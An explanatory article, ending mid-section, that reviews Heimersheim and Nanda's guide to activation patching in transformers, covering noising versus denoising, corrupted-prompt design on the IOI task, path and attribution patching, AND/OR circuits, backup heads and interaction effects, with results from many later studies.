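# Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching

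## What activation patching is and what the guide offers

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the values it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

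Patching experiments are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) collect their advice on which experiments to run, what the results are evidence for, and how to measure the effect of a patch.

### From a prompt to next-token scores

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

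Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a layer has many of them, each free to look for something different. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") is a bank of simple units called neurons, and it works on one position at a time. Neither kind replaces the residual stream. Each reads the stream, computes an output and adds that output to it. At any position, then:

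final stream = starting vector of the token + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

After the last layer, the model uses the final stream to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to add up to one gives probabilities, from which the model draws the next token. For "The Colosseum is in", a model that has learned the landmark's location gives "Rome" a high logit.

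Since the final stream is a sum, we can read off how much each term pushes towards "Rome" without running experiments, but a component's direct contribution can differ a great deal from its causal importance. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two in reward models, which output a single score for the quality of a reply instead of the logits a language model outputs. For one pair of replies in the Skywork model, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions, yet patching them did almost nothing. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer. Each test used only one pair of replies, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A plausible general explanation is that an early component may write nothing towards the answer itself and still supply what all the later ones read.

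### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda break a simple patching experiment into six steps. With their example filled in, they run as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one key respect. "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in the landmark.
2. Choose which activations to patch, here the outputs of the MLP layers.
3. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", the source prompt, and save those outputs.
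4. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the destination prompt, and overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the saved Louvre version.
5. See how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" have changed.
6. Do the same for the next MLP layer, and so on through the model.

Step 4 directly overwrites only the chosen output. Every later layer computes as usual on a residual stream in which one term of the sum comes from another run, so the measured effect includes the resulting changes in those layers' outputs.

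Suppose, for illustration, that the unpatched Colosseum run gives "Rome" a logit of 16 and "Paris" 10, and the Louvre run gives the reverse. If patching the MLP in layer 3 brings both to 13, that layer carries much of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. If patching layer 10 leaves the logits at 16 and 10, either layer 10 carries none of that information or another component makes up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the result of a patched run typically falls between those of the two unpatched runs, as with layer 3 here.

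Patching can also flip the model's answer completely. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the Louvre. They copied the residual stream at the word "Tower" at layer 20 over the last piece of "Colosseum", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". That is a much bigger intervention than swapping one MLP output, because the stream at layer 20 contains everything the earlier layers have added at that position. The result also doesn't show whether the same information is present elsewhere, so researchers sweep over many layers and positions. A sweep needs a fresh run for every patch. On an eight-billion-parameter reward model, Nadaf needed about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor to patch all 64 attention and MLP layers for a single pair of replies.

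Activations can be copied in either direction between a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, a variant that loses or changes it. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. The experiment above is noising if the behaviour under study is the recall of "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda treat denoising as a test of what is sufficient and noising as a test of what is necessary, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

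They also distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, the experimenter patches components one at a time, usually in a sweep like the one above, to see which might be involved. The goal is to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. In confirmatory patching, the experimenter already has a proposed circuit and patches many components at once to test it. One such test is to noise everything outside the circuit. If the proposal is right, the model should still give the correct answer.

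### Why patch when one could switch parts off

An alternative to activation patching is ablation, which overwrites an activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, to see what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in most situations, mainly because it is more precise. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing an activation removes all the information it carries, so if the model then answers incorrectly, the experimenter cannot tell which missing piece of information caused the error.

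A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the experimenter can choose what to study by choosing the prompts. If the original prompt is in English and about the Colosseum, patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change only the language. A third pair of prompts keeps both the language and the landmark, but one prompt is about the Colosseum's city and the other about its country. Patching between those two identifies the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model looks up.

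A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Say a component writes some piece of information into the stream with strength *a*, and each unit of strength moves the output score by *b*. Then:

- zero ablation changes the score by −*b* × *a*(destination)
- a patch changes the score by *b* × (*a*(source) − *a*(destination))

A component that represents "this is English" with strength 5 in both prompts has a patching effect of zero and an ablation effect of −5*b*. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified one-block network, where ablation means deleting a component from the network's weights. In that network, the two effects depend on different quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

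Patching cannot detect a component that does the same job in both prompts, however heavily the model depends on it, while ablation can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, presents patching as the basic causal test of a proposed circuit but recommends combining it with ablation and other checks. That seems right, and it is consistent with the guide's advice, which is about which method to try first.

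Heimersheim and Nanda also give a secondary reason for patching. Patched activations come from real text, so they tend to keep the network closer to its usual states. A vector of zeros may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the question being studied. Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an activation saved from one prompt can still be inconsistent with the other activations in a different prompt.

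### The standard test case

Much of the guide's discussion uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The task suits patching well because the answer is a single token, the rule is simple (pick the name that has appeared only once), and changing a name or two yields a corrupted prompt of the same length. For example, if the second sentence starts with "Mary" instead, the right answer becomes "John". The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for such experiments, also uses IOI as its worked example.

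In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a group called name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

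Backup heads and negative heads complicate patching this circuit. If an experimenter ablates a name mover head, a backup head that was mostly inactive takes over part of its function, so the original head looks less important than it was. Negative heads consistently lower the score of the correct answer.

### What kind of document the guide is

Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda first shared a version of their guide, titled "Everything Activation Patching", in July 2023 with scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They published it in April 2024 as *How to use and interpret activation patching*, both as a paper and as a forum post. The post opens by describing its contents as the pair's "experience and opinions" on best practice. It is for people who already know the basic idea, and refers other readers to a tutorial.

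The guide offers little evidence for its advice. Its arguments rest mostly on toy circuits: three components wired together as a logical AND or OR, and an imaginary two-part circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The only plot from a real network shows how different measures of the same patching experiment behave across the layers of GPT-2 medium. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since a single counterexample from a toy circuit is enough to show that an inference is invalid, but toy circuits are poor evidence of how often the problem occurs in real models.

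*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024), first posted in September 2023, complements the guide with controlled comparisons. Zhang and Nanda found little consensus in the literature on how to patch, and they systematically tested how the choice of measure and the method of corrupting a prompt affect the results.

### Who uses it, and for what

Papers from 2026 cite the guide mainly for its vocabulary and measures. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) follows the guide in treating denoising as a test of sufficiency, then patches the network block by block in both directions. The results from the two directions agree for the first block but not for the later ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites the guide and Zhang and Nanda's paper for a way of scoring patches that it calls standard. Nadaf's software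 tool follows the same scheme, with three modes: noising (the default), denoising and zero ablation.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, also cite the guide for their measures, and their experiment shows what carefully chosen prompts can achieve. They gave language models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by examples and a number. They wanted to find where a model stores whether the condition holds, separately from which word to output.

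In the destination prompt the number was above 5, so the answer was "dog". One of their source prompts swapped the two words in the rule and used a number that failed the condition, so its answer was also "dog". They copied the residual stream at the last token from this source into the destination run, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, patching at any of layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "cat" in at least 97% of cases. The natural reading is that the patch carried over "condition false" and the destination run applied its own rule to it. From layer 23 onwards the same patch left the answer as "dog", because by then the stream carried the chosen word. Zeroing those layers could not have shown whether the stream carried the condition's result or the chosen word.

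Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause produces its effect through intermediate variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use this framework to survey interpretability research in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They argue that most studies rely on ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundation, and they propose sorting studies by the kind of intermediate variable they examine and how they search for the ones that matter. In an exploratory sweep over MLP outputs, for example, the outputs are the candidate variables, and patching them one after another is the search.

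## Choosing the prompts and the parts to patch

A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of", which a model should complete with "Germany", and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which should give "America". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with Merkel rather than Biden. It misses components that identify the answer as a country or the sentence as being about a political leader. To find the country components, an experimenter could use "Angela Merkel is the wife of" as the second prompt, since its answer is a person.

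The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment is about. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, makes the stronger claim that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments corrupt prompts in two ways, by swapping the correct option's symbol or by swapping its content.

### Five ways to corrupt one sentence

The guide's main example is the IOI prompt about the bottle of milk, in which the names appear as "John and Mary … John" and the answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list five kinds of corruption and what each one traces. The last column of the table below follows from what each corrupted prompt shares with the clean one.

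| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names | Position and repetition (the first name repeats in both prompts) |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and its position | Components that only read the first two names |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer | Its position (second in both prompts) |
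| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats at all | Components that only read the first two names |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All components relevant to the task | Which component does what |

Comparing rows is often more informative than reading any single row. If a head matters under "John and Mary … Mary" but not under "Mary and John … Mary", it probably carries the answer's position rather than its name. None of the five corruptions affects components that only predict that some name comes next.

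The third row of the guide's table describes a prompt in which the names change position while the subject and the indirect object stay the same, but in the example Mary has become the giver. The example fits the property listed beside it, so the description is probably wrong. The prompt "Mary and John … John" would match the description and make a useful sixth corruption. The answer is still "Mary" and only its position changes. Neither unpatched run should answer "John", so if a patch pushes the model towards "John", the patched component probably carries information about position. Thavarasa and Sukumar used the same method when they patched between two prompts that both called for "dog" and got "cat".

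For exploratory patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes between prompts, which make it easier to tell what a component tracks. Narrow changes also make both directions of patching more useful. Otherwise, denoising tends to miss components because restoring one rarely helps when much else is still corrupted, and noising tends to flag too many because there are many ways to break an answer.

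Confirmatory patching, by contrast, needs a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Suppose the proposed circuit leaves out the heads that track position, and the experimenter noises everything outside it with activations from "Mary and John … Mary". The corrupted activations in the omitted heads still encode the right position, so the model answers correctly and the incomplete circuit passes the test. Noising with activations from "Alice and Bob … Charlie" would reveal that the circuit is incomplete.

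Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts tested, even if it is wide. For example, a circuit found on sentences with two names is not yet evidence about how the model handles sentences with three.

### Random noise or a similar word

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the clean prompt instead of writing a second one. They added random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the starting vectors of its key tokens. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in a similar token, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower".

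They began with Meng's question of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, several neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. Across the window sizes they tried, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with token replacement.

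The reason may be that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information, as results on the IOI task suggest. On clean prompts, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as usual and attended to "John" instead. When they added noise to the second "John", attention to "Mary" fell to 0.26 and "John" received 0.21, so the heads no longer clearly favored either name. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally reduce the name movers' attention to "John". On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this gave 1.04 after token replacement but 0.49 after noise.

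Both papers therefore recommend real prompts where possible. Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, though. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

The choice of word to corrupt mattered just as much. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three name movers with five of the six combinations of corruption method and measure, but no longer found the heads that steer them.

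This is likely because "Mary" is not in the prompt "Alice and Bob … John", so the name movers cannot attend to it even when the signal to ignore "John" is restored. An experimenter who tried only one of these corruptions would have missed about half of the findings.

### Do reworded prompts give different circuits?

Researchers often speak of "the IOI circuit" as though the circuit didn't depend on the wording of the prompt. Several groups tested this assumption in 2026. Most of them described a circuit as a set of connections between components.

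In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied three tasks in two small models. For each task, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every possible template.

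*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result without patching, by tracing which signals cause each attention head to attend where it does. IOI circuits again formed clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on finer details of wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which a sweep over whole heads could easily miss.

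However, low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. The task was to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different token-frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from two samples of the same band shared only 39%.

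Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found in only one band improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. They conclude that extraction picks one of many circuits that perform the same computation.

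An example in *Query Circuits* (2025) fits this view. A standard method failed to extract a good circuit from one IOI prompt, but small circuits extracted from paraphrases of that prompt worked on the original. The extraction was at fault, so the failure doesn't imply that the model handled the paraphrases differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not vary the wording, so their result doesn't settle the matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) come closer in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where they wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They extracted a circuit from one variant and tested it on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

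In one large failure, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for retrieving the first item in a list kept 93% of the model's performance on that item but only 27% on the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other. However, some variants go well beyond rewording, such as IOI with three people instead of two.

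Pooling the prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an even mixture of arithmetic prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means matching the full model, the circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits extracted from one task alone did no better on that task and failed on the other. A good score on a mixed dataset therefore doesn't imply a single mechanism.

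I would put more weight on the transfer tests than on overlap.

Some changes to a prompt's structure seem to make a model use different parts, but this may not be true of every paraphrase. It therefore makes sense to test a circuit on each wording separately before pooling the results.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need corrupted prompts. It averages gradients over paraphrases and ranks components by what the paraphrases have in common. On GPT-2 small, its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the known circuit. But averaging over paraphrases assumes that they share a mechanism, which is the point in dispute.

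### From whole layers to single connections

The experimenter must also decide how large a part to patch. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, and if necessary to individual neurons. Path patching, which tests a connection between two components, comes last.

One reason for this order is that finer sweeps take many more patches. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, and the IOI prompt has 15 tokens. A sweep over the residual stream takes 12 × 15 = 180 patches. Patching every head at every position takes 2,160, and patching every neuron at every position takes 552,960. A coarse sweep shows which layers and positions are worth patching in finer detail.

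Patching several layers together can give a different result from adding up their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored neighbouring MLP layers jointly, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and interpreting any joint result as a property of the whole group.

The size of the parts also affects how much a task's circuit varies from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from heads and MLP layers and once from neurons. For each task, they collected the parts that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. This common set covered a median of 88.6% of a single-prompt circuit when the parts were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

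The coarse circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Under the main extraction method, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. Switching off neuron circuits did far more damage to their own task. Li and Subramani tested this with ablation, which removes everything a component does, so patching might have shown more specificity. Even so, a head or MLP layer that turns up in an IOI sweep may well turn up in sweeps for unrelated tasks.

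Path patching answers a question that these sweeps leave open. An ordinary patch to component A affects every later component that reads A's output. In path patching, only one chosen component, C, receives the patched value. Because the residual stream is a sum, this amounts to changing one term in C's input:

input to C = original stream − A's original output + A's output from the source run

Heimersheim and Nanda patch individual paths between components to distinguish two arrangements. In mediation, A affects C only through a third component, B. In amplification, A affects C directly, while B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the signal. An ordinary sweep shows that A and B matter in both cases. Patching only the path from A to C has no effect under mediation but a clear effect under amplification.

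GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible connections between heads in different layers, so it makes sense to narrow down the candidates first. But a sweep over heads can discard some that matter. After their sweeps missed most of the name movers, Zhang and Nanda concluded that recovering the full IOI circuit takes path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### Attribution patching

In large models even a sweep over heads can be too slow. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attribution patching, a fast approximation that Nanda described in 2023. Instead of making each patch, it uses the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as an activation changes slightly:

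estimated effect = gradient × (source activation − destination activation)

For an activation with many numbers, the experimenter adds the products together. Two ordinary runs provide the activations and one backward pass provides all the gradients, which is enough to compute an estimate for every component at once.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the new activation. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until its input has risen by 2, and a patch raises that input by 3. The initial rate is zero, so the estimated effect through that neuron is zero, although the real patch activates it.

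Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the resulting errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects for IOI, 7–44% for a task about comparing numbers, and 42–69% for factual recall. The choice of corruption may explain part of the gap, because IOI used an ordinary name swap while the other two tasks used a random token.

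Most of attribution patching's error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and the patched component's own curvature predicted that error poorly. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect on IOI but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have dropped it.

Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation changes. This moved the head up to 12th place. They also use the term's size relative to the original estimate to flag components that need correcting. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute.

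The correction can increase the error. On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while splitting it into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%. The correction helped little with factual recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

These errors also matter for the dispute about wording, because Rai and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used refinements of attribution patching to extract their circuits. The results of such methods can depend heavily on their settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in for a number-comparison task in a Llama model. The resulting circuit and the typical one shared less than 9% of their combined connections. Attribution patching is a reasonable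 way to shortlist components, but those components still need to be tested with real patches.

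## Choosing the direction of the patch and reading the result

Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient when the rest of the model is corrupted, while noising tests whether it is necessary when the rest is clean. A component can pass one test and fail the other because its effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits, each made of three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. A and B feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. In the AND circuit, C works only if both A and B have their clean values. In the OR circuit, either one is enough. The table shows the result of every single-component patch.

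| Patch | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A | No effect (B is still corrupted) | Restores the behaviour |
| Denoise B | No effect (A is still corrupted) | Restores the behaviour |
| Denoise C | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |
| Noise A | Breaks the behaviour | No effect (B is still clean) |
| Noise B | Breaks the behaviour | No effect (A is still clean) |
| Noise C | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

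In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, and the results are reversed. The guide's entry on noising the OR circuit has a misprint: "only denoising C restores the output" should be "only noising C breaks the output". The entry's last sentence should also state that noising, not denoising, found just one component.

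In real transformers, a later attention head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that can do the same job behave like an OR gate. Experimenters rarely know in advance which arrangement they have, so a null result in one direction is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Noising may have no effect because another component can do the same job, and denoising may have no effect because the component depends on another that is still corrupted.

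### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

The guide's other toy circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer, L0H0, copies the embedding (the starting vector) of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

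Noising identifies both embeddings, the head, and the neuron, since corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. The neuron's clean value is sufficient because it comes from a run in which the neuron had already received both words. Patching it in carries over the result of the earlier steps without restoring the steps themselves, even though the neuron needed the head to complete the phrase in that run.

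This is why Heimersheim and Nanda say that successful denoising identifies a "cross-section" of the circuit. A commenter on their forum post explained that a cross-section is a set of nodes whose removal splits the circuit in two. The neuron alone is one. Path patching reveals another, because denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron at the same time also restores the answer. To keep the answer while noising every other path, the experimenter must leave clean not only those two paths but also the path from the head to the neuron. These three paths make up the full circuit.

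The cross-section rule doesn't hold for OR circuits, however. Denoising A restores the behaviour, but removing A doesn't split the circuit, because B still provides a route to C.

The Nobel example also shows why the guide tests a proposed circuit by noising everything outside it. Suppose a researcher thinks the neuron is the whole circuit. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", which seems to confirm the idea. But noising everything else corrupts the head, so the neuron computes its value from a corrupted input. The model then no longer answers "Prize", which shows that the proposed circuit is missing the head.

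Experimenters can also check what each path carries. If the path through the head carries only the word "Nobel", replacing its activations with those from the prompt "Nobel Y", where Y is a random word, should make no difference. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as essentially causal scrubbing, a method for testing circuits that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022.

A circuit that passes such tests may not be the smallest one that does, because adding irrelevant heads to a sufficient circuit leaves it sufficient. The whole model, for example, passes trivially. The guide therefore does not claim that these circuits are minimal. An OR gate may not even have a unique smallest circuit, since a circuit that keeps only A works as well as one that keeps only B.

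### Combining both directions in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, derive the same asymmetry for idealised gates and add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which C is the sum of A and B. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. Noising A lowers C from 2 to 1, and denoising A raises it from 0 to 1, so both directions find it. This gives a way to sort the connections in a circuit:

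- connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates
- connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates
- connections that both find belong to ADDER gates

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they should miss parts of OR gates. In a one-layer toy transformer, a version of attribution patching missed both inputs to an OR gate. A method that removes connections one at a time found only one input, because removing either input made the other necessary. The order of the search determined which one it found.

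Chen and colleagues then modified three circuit-finding methods to use both directions and tested them on GPT-2 small, using IOI and two other tasks. At equal size, the combined circuits were more complete than those from noising alone, meaning that removing them did more damage to the model's performance. They also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 connections on IOI, two noising circuits from different seeds differed by about 90 more connections than two combined circuits did under one method, and by about 22 and 5 more under the other two. The method with the largest gain averages scores learned separately for the two directions, so part of its gain may come from the averaging itself, which would reduce random variation even without OR gates.

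Faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output, did not improve overall, except with the method based on attribution patching. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, but their theory predicts the result. One input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output, so a circuit that omits the other loses no faithfulness. A circuit that omits both does lose some, which fits the exception. Faithfulness is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit includes all the redundant parts.

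The sorting also depends on how large a change the experimenter counts as an effect. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising one, many ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits about the same number of connections.

The resulting gates make sense for IOI. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function, which suggests that the heads in an OR gate are interchangeable.

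### Backup heads and the 70% figure

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a name mover head and its backup as the two inputs to an OR gate. In a strict OR gate, noising only the name mover would have no effect, but they write that in practice the backup compensates only partly. If the original head adds X to a logit, the backup makes up for about 0.7X, so noising the original head shows an effect of about 0.3X. A head that adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" would seem to add only about 0.9.

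The figure of roughly 70% comes from *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole attention layers, not individual heads, in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it recalled facts in response to 1,209 prompts. It applies to the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, and combines two responses. A later attention layer contributes more, which is the backup behaviour the guide has in mind, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lower it by less. For layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, almost the entire response came from the MLP layers.

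The paper therefore supports the guide's point that compensation is usually partial, but not the use of 0.7 as a rule for backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned backup heads because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but the paper finds that the Chinchilla model compensates without such training.

### Interaction effects

In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, gave a more general account of why the two directions disagree. Causal mediation analysis already has a name for the gap, the interaction effect. It measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

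noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

To calculate the interaction, let Y be the output score in a given run:

interaction = Y(everything clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(everything else clean) + Y(everything corrupted)

The toy gates illustrate what the sign of the interaction means. If the output is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 otherwise, component A's interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR circuit. In the ADDER example, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

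Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Their corrupted prompts replaced all the names and used each new name only once, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie". The score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the name repeated in the original prompt. The table shows four heads from the known circuit.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
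|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |

L9H6 ranks second of 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the correct answer. Denoising alone would make L5H5 look almost irrelevant. Its effect is close to zero, probably because the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "John" or "Mary", so a restored signal that "John" occurs twice has nothing to act on.

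The size of the interaction depends on how much the corruption changes the component, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how non-linear the later computation is. If any of these is zero, there is no interaction. That supports the guide's advice to use narrow changes in exploratory work. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, noising and denoising gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.92. When all the names changed, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. But with swapped names, noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26.

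A negative interaction also doesn't prove that a head has a backup. Four of the known backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions. But removing the name movers changed the noising effect of three of them by at most 0.02, so those three didn't take over from the name movers. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction close to zero, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Finding real backups still requires patching several heads together.

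The measured contribution of a group of heads, like that of a single head, depends on what else the experimenter has patched. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

### Does a successful patch reveal the model's own mechanism?

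A patch can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patches to a single direction within an activation. Such a patch replaces the destination activation's component along that direction with the source activation's component and leaves the rest unchanged.

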